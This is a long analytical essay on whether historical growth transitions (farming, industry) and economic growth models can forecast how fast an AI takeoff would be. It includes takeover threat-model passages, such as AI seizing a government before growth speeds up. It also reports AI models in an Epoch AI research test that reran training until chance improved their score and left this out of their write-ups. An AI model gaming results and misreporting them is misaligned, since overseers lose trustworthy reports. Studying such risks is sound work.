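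These clocks differ because nobody has established what set the pace. It seems most likely to have depended on people, who had to move, have children, learn new trades and put up buildings. If AI still depends on people to adopt it, as electricity did, then human generations are the relevant clock and "less than one doubling" is a coincidence. If AI systems could build and run new businesses with little human help, none of the three clocks would be very relevant.

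### Who shared the gains

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that the gains have spread more widely with each transition. When humans outgrew the other primates, a single species gained nearly everything. Farmers displaced many foragers, but others took up farming or married into farming families. Britain industrialized first, and other countries then copied its machines or sold it goods. Hanson thinks people got better at trading and at learning from strangers, so he expects the next transition's gains to spread at least as widely as industry's did. A takeoff in which one AI project outgrows the rest of the world would reverse this trend.

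Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's expectation that many people would invent and improve AI over decades, each building on the others' work, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. Christiano expects something similar for different reasons. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he says that the first developers of very capable AI will probably work in a world already full of AI that is almost as good. They couldn't use their system to take over every vulnerable computer, because cruder systems would already have done so.

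The trend has only three points, and its unit changes from species to populations to countries. Calling the gains "shared" also needs qualification, because although most countries eventually gained from industry, the gap between the richest and the poorest grew enormously.

Yudkowsky objects to the choice of precedent. Foragers could learn to farm, and Japanese engineers could learn to build steam engines, because they had the same kind of brain as the people who did it first, but chimpanzees could not learn to do what humans did. In a conversation published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have but nowhere near 10% of the effect on the world. If the first project to build a sufficiently general AI crosses a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans, its rivals will be unable to copy what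 it does, and the transitions to farming and industry are the wrong comparison.

But rival AI projects are much more alike than humans and chimpanzees. They hire from the same pool of researchers and train similar systems on similar chips. What the objection needs is for one project to cross the threshold well before the others, and how long "well before" is depends on the growth rate. A lead is worth

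2^(length of the lead ÷ doubling time)

Farmers in the Middle East had a lead of about 4,000 years over Britain, which is 4.4 farming doublings, or growth by a factor of 21. It isn't surprising that farmers so often displaced foragers. During industrialization, output per person in the leading country grew by about 1% a year, so a century's lead multiplied it by only 2.7, and the followers had time to catch up.

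This suggests that groups shared the gains from industry because copying was quick relative to growth, which weakens Hanson's argument if his own growth forecast is right. Suppose one project is six months ahead. Its output would be twice its rivals' if output doubles every six months, but about 8,000 times theirs if it doubles every two weeks. Wide sharing would then require rivals to copy advances within weeks. Copying software can be that fast, but a company can also keep its best system secret, and farming was much harder to hide.

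### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. A slow takeoff in this sense would still be the fastest economic change in history, but several years of extraordinary growth would serve as a warning.

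AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied Christiano's threshold to slower economies by checking whether world output had ever doubled in n years without first doubling in 4n years. This happened between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000. It probably also happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when output doubled in 6,000 years without an earlier doubling in 24,000. It didn't happen in the Industrial Revolution. Christiano had meant the threshold to be faster than any precedent and accepted that he had been wrong, though he doubts the numbers. He has good reason to, since both exceptions rest on unreliable early population estimates.

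Under this definition, the two accounts of economic history also lead to different expectations about takeoff. On the single-process view, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, so each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. If B is 2 or less, each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the last, and a four-year doubling always comes before a one-year doubling. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 and Kremer at 1.22, so extending either curve implies a slow takeoff. A separate new growth mode could bring either a slow or a fast one.

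*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually and still miss Christiano's definition. If AI is a tiny part of the economy for most of its development, its growth won't show up in world output until it is nearly as large as everything else. Christiano's reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* works through the case where AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that

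total output = AI output + human output

Suppose AI output triples every year while human output stays at about 1. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output also reaches 1, because over the next year AI output grows to 3 and the total grows from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 1, which took the total from about 1 to 2, with ordinary growth in human output making up the small remainder. Total output therefore completes a four-year doubling just as the first one-year doubling begins, so this takeoff barely counts as slow.

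If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, since total output then rises from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output. In the four years before that, AI adds about 12% to the economy. On this model, the question is therefore whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three a year as it becomes large.

Christiano now puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40% to 50%, up from 30%, but nearly all of that probability is on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. He expects takeoff to be slowed because people and AI will often be more productive together than apart, so the gains start earlier, and because better AI needs more computers and experiments as well as more thinking. But takeoff could be faster if AI developers direct most of their systems to AI research long before AI is a large part of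 the economy.

Physical production would also cause delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-part essay, estimates that if robots and AI replaced every worker but every industry kept its present methods, the economy could double in about 1.1 years once it had reorganised around growth. But the industries that make machines and buildings are a small part of today's economy, and expanding them takes time. The essay's second part estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and roughly half as long to double again. Energy is only one industry, but these figures look more like Christiano's slow takeoff than a jump, even with all human labour replaced at the start.

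### Power before output

Kokotajlo, who led the AI Impacts check, thinks the most important moment is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a catastrophe from AI. He thinks the whole discussion measures the wrong thing, because AI could take us past that point while growth still looks normal. Replacing workers across the economy requires AI that is cheaper than people, and years of building factories and competing with established firms. But gaining control of a government might require only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

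Kokotajlo argues that if the Industrial Revolution is the model for AI takeoff, something like the colonial conquests could come before growth visibly speeds up. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity.

Christiano replied that growth in the conquering countries was already unusual. In his figures, the population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Those rates imply doubling times of about 500 and 180 years, compared with 900 for farming societies in general. Even the lower rate, sustained for 6,000 years, would have multiplied a population more than 4,000-fold, so earlier societies can't have grown that fast for long. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the leading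 countries is a better measure than world output, and came to think the case supported his argument less than he had thought.

The British figures aren't conclusive either. The Black Death killed a large share of the population in the middle of the period, and recovery took centuries, so some of the fast growth after 1500 was catching up. English productivity also didn't start to grow until about 1600, after Spain had conquered Mexico and Peru.

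Those conquests support Kokotajlo on timing, because they show that control over territory can change hands before output does. But they differ critically from the case of AI, because European diseases killed a large part of the population of the Americas and the Spanish had many local allies. Ships and guns alone might not have been enough, so the conquests are poor evidence about how large a technological advantage is needed to take control.

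Yudkowsky goes further than Kokotajlo and expects AI to have little effect on growth before it ends the world. In the 2021 conversation, he argues that regulation keeps output on its usual path. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes years, and better AI can't build houses where building them is illegal. Christiano answers that this describes less of the economy than Yudkowsky thinks, because there is plenty of room to improve factories, solar panels, robots and chips, and it would be odd for every country to forbid all of it.

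They also disagree about whether a dangerous system would have less capable predecessors. Christiano thinks that if one AI system could transform the world in a day, an earlier one would already have done it in a month. Yudkowsky compares AI to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny difference in design can have a huge effect. If each splitting atom causes 0.999 others to split on average, the reaction dies out, but if it causes 1.001, the reaction grows. Neither farming nor steam power took off that abruptly. People gathered wild grain before they planted it, and Britain's steam engines took sixty years from Watt's patent to match its water wheels. But these transitions can't rule out a threshold in AI, because neither involved building minds.

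### A small sector inside a slow economy

Hanson's account implies that if AI is the start of a new growth mode, it should already be visible as a small part of the economy growing at roughly the new rate. Christiano similarly reasons that AI should overtake people when it is improving about as fast as they do, and he expects its usefulness at that point to double in about a year rather than weeks. The whole economy then speeds up as the fast-growing part becomes a larger share of it.

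The next table quantifies this for an automated sector that doubles every year or every two years while the rest of the economy grows by 3.7% a year.

| Sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy, sector doubling yearly | Growth, sector doubling every two years | Years since its share was 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.8% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.5 or 7.5 |
| 10% | 13% | 7.5% | 7 or 15 |
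| 50% | 52% | 23% | 10.5 or 22 |

A new sector that doubles every year or two adds a percentage point or less to growth when it makes up 1% of output, which is easy to mistake for a good year. Its effect would be obvious at 10% of output. It would grow from 1% to 10% in under four years if it doubled yearly, and in under eight if it doubled every two years. Normal growth today is therefore almost no evidence against a new growth mode that is still small.

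This is also why simple extrapolation can mislead. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researcher Ege Erdil points out that AI has automated only a very small fraction of the economy, and that extending this trend would put full automation centuries away. He uses this to show that we can't get a date just by extending a trend. For most of its history, a sector that doubles every year looks centuries away from making up a large share of the economy if projected in a straight line, and so does a sector that will stay small.

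One weakness of the table is that it holds prices fixed. If the amount of work AI does doubles while its price halves, people spend the same amount on it and its share of output at market prices doesn't rise. Computing has often behaved this way. For AI's share to rise, businesses would have to respond to lower prices by replacing enough other things with AI that they spend more on it in total.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus tested for early signs of a singularity. If information technology can readily replace other inputs, its share of spending should rise as it gets cheaper, capital should earn a rising share of income, and productivity growth should accelerate. Two of his seven tests supported an approaching singularity: capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of the capital stock. The other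 five did not, including the test for faster productivity growth. Extending even the two favourable trends put the singularity about a century away, and Nordhaus concluded that it was not near.

His data stop before the current generation of AI. Most of the tests also use totals for the whole economy, which would hardly move while the new sector made up less than 1% of it. The tests are therefore better at ruling out a transition that is well advanced than one that has just begun.

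### What the current figures can tell us

Several recent figures look like the start of a new mode. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train AI models has been doubling every six months. In his reply about perfect substitutes, Christiano guessed that AI revenue was in the billions of dollars and growing two- to fourfold a year. At that pace, revenue starting from $10 billion would reach 1% of world output in three and a half to seven years.

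Rapid growth in computing power and revenue would also fit an ordinary investment boom. A company can double the computing power behind its largest model by spending more or by using more of the chips it already has, but neither can go on for long without larger sales. Windows on Theory notes that sustaining exponential growth in inputs gets exponentially harder. Fast-growing revenue is also common in young industries. Revenue overstates AI's contribution to output because part of it pays for chips and electricity that other industries produce. However, it leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay.

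The data-centre boom is easier to explain without a new growth mode. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the effects of the rising stock market. The boom is among the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history, but most of the money goes on imports. The GDP effect comes from constructing and equipping buildings, and would be the same if the computers inside turned out to be useless. Furman calls the evidence of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

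An investment boom alone would not raise productivity for long. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reports that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. American labour productivity grew faster than that during the computing boom of the late 1990s, and no new growth mode followed.

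A fast-growing sector does not always show how fast the whole economy will later grow. In Britain, railway capital per worker doubled about every three and a half years between 1830 and 1850, but the whole economy never grew that fast. Someone in 1850 looking for a small sector already growing at the rate of the next economy would have picked the railways, and would have wrongly expected the whole economy to double every three or four years. Once the main lines were built, there was less reason to build more, and railways still needed people to lay the track, drive the trains and make the goods they carried.

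AI could level off for the same reasons. It would look less like the railways if AI companies paid for most of their new capacity out of sales to the rest of the economy, and if each new data centre took less human labour to build, supply and run than the last. Growth in training budgets and construction spending isn't evidence of either, because that spending would also rise in a boom that was about to end.

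## How do forecasts built on mechanisms work, and what do they take from history?

Whether AI's growth levels off as the railways' did depends on how much of the work behind that growth AI can take over. Economists study this with mechanism-based forecasts, which model the causes of growth and assign a number to each. These forecasts don't assume that AI resembles farming or steam power, but many of their numbers come from a time when people did nearly all the research.

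### The basic equation

Most of these models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for how research produces technology:

new technology per year = c × R^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. Lambda (λ) measures what extra effort adds. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year, while a smaller λ means that they partly duplicate each other's work. Phi (φ) measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. It is above zero if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and below zero if they mostly use up the easy ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

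growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

As long as φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Now suppose that AI does the research, and that the amount it does grows in step with A. R is then proportional to A, so

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ + φ − 1)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth again, with λ + φ − 1 in place of B. If λ + φ − 1 is +0.2, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months, and the curve reaches infinity after 7.7 years. If λ + φ − 1 is −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the tenth takes three and a half years if the first again takes one. The two paths are hard to tell apart at first, because the second doubling takes about ten months in one case and fourteen in the other.

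Past growth can show which side of zero an activity is on. If technology and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that

λ / (1 − φ) = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

Economists call this ratio the return to research. Growth accelerates if it is above 1, or equivalently if λ + φ − 1 is above zero. But the ratio doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates. It is 1.25 when λ is 1 and φ is 0.2, and also when λ is 0.4 and φ is 0.68. The curve reaches infinity after 7.7 years in the first case and 18.5 years in the second.

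### From research to the whole economy

Much of the later work starts from Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Its central idea is the accumulable input, which people can increase by investing output, as they can with machines but not land. If doubling all accumulable inputs more than doubles output, growth speeds up. Falling birth rates stopped labour from being accumulable, and AI could make it accumulable again.

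Besides theories of the distant past, Davidson used models that economists had built to explain the steady growth of the last century. When he changed one assumption so that machines could replace workers, most of the models produced explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise find that growth rises dramatically even if machines take over production but not research.

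If AI doesn't replace researchers, the same theory makes stagnation plausible as population growth slows. The experts in a survey that Davidson cites all thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. That is some evidence against explosive growth, but the survey included no questions about advanced AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at six out of ten on average.

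Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers on the argument. They combine machines and AI workers into one accumulable input, and define β as the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if

return to research + β > 1

For the American economy, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate a return to research of about 0.32. Research alone would therefore not sustain an acceleration, but research combined with a β above about 0.68 would. β would be 1 if doubling every factory, machine and AI worker doubled output. It would be lower if land or energy limited production, but it could still exceed 0.68. It would fall below that level in an economy as dependent on land as England's was before 1760, when land's exponent was 0.54.

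Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument needs no new technology at all. If AI workers are cheap enough, investment can multiply them quickly. In their model the economy grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. From the price of computing and an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, they put the cost at about $15,000, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, people would have to save everything they produced. A third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years would cause a surge in output, possibly a temporary one.

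They then consider nine objections, including regulation, a shortage of inputs that nobody can increase quickly, and a preference for things made by people. In their view, none of these rules out explosive growth, and many critics name a limit without working out how much growth it would still allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They report that Davidson's tentative figure was 30% if AI became advanced enough.

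Their review also describes a model Hanson published in 2001, in which machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3% a year to around 40%. At that rate, output doubles about every two years, compared with every two weeks in his forecast from past growth modes.

### What bottlenecks do

These equations treat all work as interchangeable. Suppose instead that output requires two equally weighted tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, so that one is a poor replacement for the other. Then

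output = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

where x and y are the amounts of each task. When both are 1, output is 1. If AI makes the first task free and unlimited, 1/x falls to zero and output becomes 2y, so it has only doubled. A report that takes a day to write and a day to check behaves in the same way. If the writing becomes instant, one person can finish twice as many reports, and checking then takes all their time. If the people who used to do the first task move to the second, y doubles too and output quadruples, but that gain also comes only once.

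Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the remaining tasks weak links. Their general formula is

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − share))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and "share" is the share of income that the automated tasks earn. Suppose AI did all the cognitive work that now earns a third of American income, without limit and at no cost. Output would rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and to more than three times its old level if σ is 0.75. At a σ of 1 it would be infinite. The formula doesn't move the displaced workers to other tasks, so it understates the gain if they find new work.

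Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, the average in studies of how easily capital replaces labour. They also point to computers, whose share of American income has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if cheap computing were a poor substitute for everything else.

To forecast growth, they let automation spread to more tasks, in research as well as production, and try two rates of machine improvement. In the slow version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises only to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast version, all machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030,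 and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast version's growth rate starts at 4.2% in 2020, which is already higher than actual growth was.

The slow version depends on a shaky measurement. Nobody keeps records of how many tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool, whose answers put the share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation spread half as fast, their estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Past data also can't show whether AI will ever do the last few tasks. In the slow version, growth looks the same for the first 75 years whether 3% of tasks can never be automated or all of them eventually are, and it differs only after that.

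Bottlenecks are therefore a good argument against a jump soon after AI masters coding or office work. Whether they prevent one later depends on how fast automation reaches the remaining tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will not speed up much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another's tools, while higher output pays for more research. When software research is fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors is also automated, output in the paper's simple simulation becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads quickly enough.

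*GATE* (2025) describes an Epoch AI model that lets people try out such assumptions. Its three linked modules trace how investment in AI leads to better chips and software, then to automation and output, and back to investment. Users choose how well AI and people substitute for each other, how much computing full automation requires and how quickly companies can build. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts the model as support for very rapid growth in gross world product, but the strength of that support depends on how realistic the chosen settings are.

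### Does research ability keep pace?

The basic equation produced hyperbolic growth because research effort grew in step with technology. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar assumption about AI, that greater intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Chalmers supports this assumption with one example, the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who worked before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that self-improving AI will soon be vastly more intelligent than people. He thinks the weaker claims about economic growth are contentious but deserve serious consideration.

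He gives five reasons for doubt: such a strong claim needs strong evidence, ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, energy and the laws of physics set limits, and intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. His main example of ideas getting harder to find is the computer chip, where keeping up the usual pace of improvement took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

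By the measure these models use, though, the chip industry looks successful. Chips that double in performance every two years double more than 21 times over that period, while an 18-fold increase in research is only about four doublings. The return to research is therefore around five doublings of performance for each doubling of research. Progress can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

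Thorstad's last reason is a more serious problem. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. If research effort grows only as A^k, with k below 1, the condition for acceleration becomes

k × return to research > 1

With a return of five, a k above 0.2 would be enough. With a return of 1, k would have to be above 1.

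Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate these quantities for AI software. They assume that training efficiency triples each year, so that a given ability takes a third as much computing as it did the year before. They assume that research effort also triples, which gives a return of 1. They measure ability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. For the process to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived, which makes k about 0.6. On these figures, progress would slow if people stopped adding researchers and computers, but the 9% appears to be rising.

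Both numbers are uncertain. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, and the 15% depends on how fast efficiency grows. Published estimates of that growth at the scale of the largest models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. At 2.5-fold the threshold rises to 18%, and at tenfold it falls to 7%, which AI would already have passed. Research effort may also have more than tripled, which would raise the threshold. The evidence is OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months.

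Models that assume full automation give faster results. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the counterpart of λ + φ − 1 is 0.39, and software quality grows ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, this takes about 17 months, without any new hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives probabilities instead of a simulation. It estimates a chance of about 50% that automated software research could sustain an acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips.

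A single number for research effort also obscures a distinction central to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), between AI becoming cheaper at research tasks it already does and AI becoming able to do new ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares research to an orchard in which AI can reach only the lower apples, so adding more AI with the same reach would soon use them up. An AI system working within that reach sped up one piece of code in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, by more than 15% over the best human version. Experts described its strategy as similar to that of the best human programmers but better executed. By contrast, people did original research to develop Muon, a new training method that cut the training time of a small language model by 21%.

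Cunningham and colleagues call such a case a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up on the parts of AI research that AI can do and then stalls on the rest. They add that AI could keep improving its own algorithms faster and faster without getting much better at the work that makes up most of the economy. Economic growth might then hardly change.

### Can AI invent a training method?

The fast forecasts depend on AI that can carry out whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of this ability from October 2026. The testers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, cut them off from the internet, and asked for a new technique for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a technique that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither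 model had seen the paper describing that technique.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and after accounting for that, the figure was 15%, which apparently came from copying older methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and reported little or nothing about this in their write-ups. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, seem to have learned about the human technique in training but still fell short of it, so having the idea was evidently not the only difficulty.

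The test covered one technique and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye think models a year older would have done far worse. It is good evidence that these models could not yet replace the people who do such work. It is much weaker evidence of how far AI speeds up researchers who check its results, which the 9% is meant to estimate. On the other hand, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers, so high scores on them may exaggerate how much of the job AI can do. Epoch AI is compiling a fuller list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides the work into more than sixty tasks. For now, the staff use their own judgement to rate how far AI automates each one.

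### Where the numbers come from

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research, American economy | 0.32 | Estimated from the past |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.3 | Estimated from the past, using capital and labour |
| Share of tasks automated | 33% in 1950, 81% in 2023 | A language model's estimate of the past |
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 or 9.5 points a year | Estimated from the past, with judgement about which rate fits AI |
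| Return to research, AI software | About 1 | Recent AI progress, mostly the work of people |
| Gain in ability from more efficient training | 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain | Current AI |
| Gain in research productivity per index point | 9% | Current AI, from engineers' own reports |
| Cost of an AI worker | $15,000 | Hardware prices, with judgement about the brain |
| Share of tasks that AI will never do | 3% or none | Judgement |
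| Chance that each feedback loop sustains itself | 50%, 65% and 80% | Judgement |

The estimates describe how quantities moved together while people did most of the research. A forecast based on them depends on the same relationship holding after AI takes over that work, so it also extrapolates, but from a relationship instead of a curve. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption openly. They combine researchers, AI systems and computing for experiments into one measure of effort, which lets them use data on human research to predict what AI research would achieve.

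Applying estimates from human research to AI research could go wrong without warning. Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0.2 while people do the research, so that λ + φ − 1 is +0.2. If copies of the same AI system duplicate each other's work more than people do, λ might fall to 0.6. The sum would then be −0.2, and growth would slow instead of exploding. The estimate from human research would have been correct when economists made it but useless afterwards, which is the Lucas critique applied to the models themselves. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction and understate growth.

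Choosing a growth theory also involves extrapolation. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* notes that in the theory behind most of these forecasts, a shortage of research talent holds growth back, so automating research speeds up growth dramatically. In rival theories, extra researchers spread out over a growing number of products, so adding many more need not raise the long-run growth rate. Both kinds of theory can explain steady growth in a century when the number of researchers rose. Erdil and Besiroglu say they are not very confident in their own even odds, partly because they must apply models to conditions in which no one has tested them.

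Researchers can check some of these relations while the transition is under way. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast training efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, which would show how well one can replace the other.

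## Once the mechanism is modelled, does the past add any evidence?

If economists had a growth model they trusted for AI, they could make a forecast without using the agricultural or industrial revolutions as evidence. Aristotle's account of arguments from examples has the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such an argument goes from an example to a general rule, then from the rule to a new case, so anyone who already has the rule doesn't need the example. If growth explodes in every economy that can manufacture workers, and AI lets an economy manufacture workers, we can conclude that growth will explode in an economy with such AI without citing the Industrial Revolution.

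Nobody has such a rule for AI, so past transitions might still help. But using them as evidence requires knowing something about how closely AI resembles them, and that knowledge may be enough to make the forecast without them.

### The extrapolator's circle

Medical researchers test chemicals on rats because they can't ethically test them on people. The results apply to people only if rats and people process the chemical the same way. To show that, researchers seem to need to know what the chemical does in people, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rats. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised this objection to animal experiments in the 1990s. The philosopher Daniel Steel named it the extrapolator's circle.

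Khosrowi's *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) gives a minimal example. In one population, X causes Z and Z causes Y. To find out whether X causes Y in a second population, a researcher checks whether both links hold there. If they do, X causes Y in the second population, and evidence from the first adds nothing to the answer.

In the growth argument, X is extra output, Z is extra researchers and Y is faster growth. If someone could show that output from AI pays for more AI researchers, and that those researchers speed up growth, they would not need the history of farming as evidence.

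Khosrowi also separates three levels at which populations can differ: the amount of a factor, the strength of its effect, and the causal structure. Suppose smaller classes raise marks, and raise them more where teachers are good. If a second school district has worse teachers, an economist can lower the prediction to allow for it, but the correction works only if teacher quality matters as much there as in the first district. The structure might also differ, so that extra tuition helps pupils in one district but harms them in another, where classmates mock anyone who needs it.

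Growth forecasts involve the same three levels of difference. The number of researchers in 1700 and in 2026 differs in amount, and economists can adjust for that. If a thousand copies of an AI system add more or fewer ideas than a thousand people, that is a difference in strength. If output can buy researchers in one period but not in the other, that is a difference in structure. A forecaster who puts the number of AI researchers into Kremer's equation has corrected only for the amount.

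### Comparing only the doubtful stages

Steel avoids the circle by comparing only the stages where source and target are likely to differ. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, retells the book's main example. Aflatoxins, poisons from mould, cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People who had eaten them had more liver cancer, but hepatitis B, which also causes the disease, was common in the same populations.

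Researchers therefore compared how the three species break the poison down. The first stage was similar in all three, but at the second, mice made the poison harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also reacted more like the cells of living rats than those of living mice. Researchers could conclude that the rat was the better guide without giving anyone the poison or tracing the whole process in people.

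Steel calls the method comparative process tracing. *Models and mechanisms* proposes it as a way to justify an extrapolation despite relevant differences and with limited information about the target. The comparison is easiest when every effect has to pass through one late stage, because any important earlier difference will show up there.

The growth loop also has stages. Output pays for more researchers, the researchers improve technology, and better technology raises output. There is little reason to think the last stage works differently with AI, so the first two are the doubtful ones. Epoch AI's October 2026 test, in which models fell far short of a human training technique, was in effect a check on the second stage, and nobody had to wait for a takeoff to run it. If AI did well on such tests, the historical record could help show what happens when such a loop runs through a whole economy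 for a long time, which no laboratory can test.

But explosive growth doesn't have to come from research. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that investment in AI workers might be enough by itself. Results on research tests, whether good or poor, therefore can't settle whether explosive growth will happen.

### A target with no data

Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method can help with most economic predictions. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so researchers were trying to explain something that had happened. But economists usually want to predict the effect of something nobody has yet tried in the target.

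Khosrowi gives the example of free bed nets, which reduced malaria in one country but which people in another might use for fishing. If nobody has handed out nets in the second country, we can't tell from its statistics how people would use them, because no part of the country has any. Handing some out would answer the question, but that would be an experiment in the target country.

Economic statistics from before the current AI systems also can't be used to show how growth responds to adding AIs that do research, because no country had any. AI now does some research, but far less than in forecasts of a fast takeoff.

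Khosrowi suggests using evidence other than statistics. Researchers could try the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask local people what they would do with a net. For AI, the equivalents are tests on separate research tasks and interviews with the engineers and managers who would use the results. But people overestimate how well they will follow a plan, and may distort their answers if they gain by it. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of AI's effect on research productivity relies on answers of this kind, so it needs support from other kinds of evidence.

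A new technology can also change the system that researchers have just studied. Trott quotes Steel's account of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. Then the quicker harvests made it worthwhile for landowners to rent combine harvesters. Poor villagers lost wages, and landowners had less reason to give the feasts and bonuses that had secured the villagers' labour. A careful study of the first few seasons would have wrongly predicted the later effects on the poor. The early effects of AI could mislead researchers in the same way, since firms and governments will reorganise as it spreads.

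### Evidence that everyone already has

Even if AI does share a mechanism with the past, there is a puzzle about how old facts can change anyone's forecast. In the Bayesian account of evidence, people hold beliefs with some probability and revise them by Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis, such as that AI will start a faster growth mode, and E is a piece of evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of H before taking E into account, and P(H | E) is the probability afterwards. E supports H if P(H | E) is higher than P(H).

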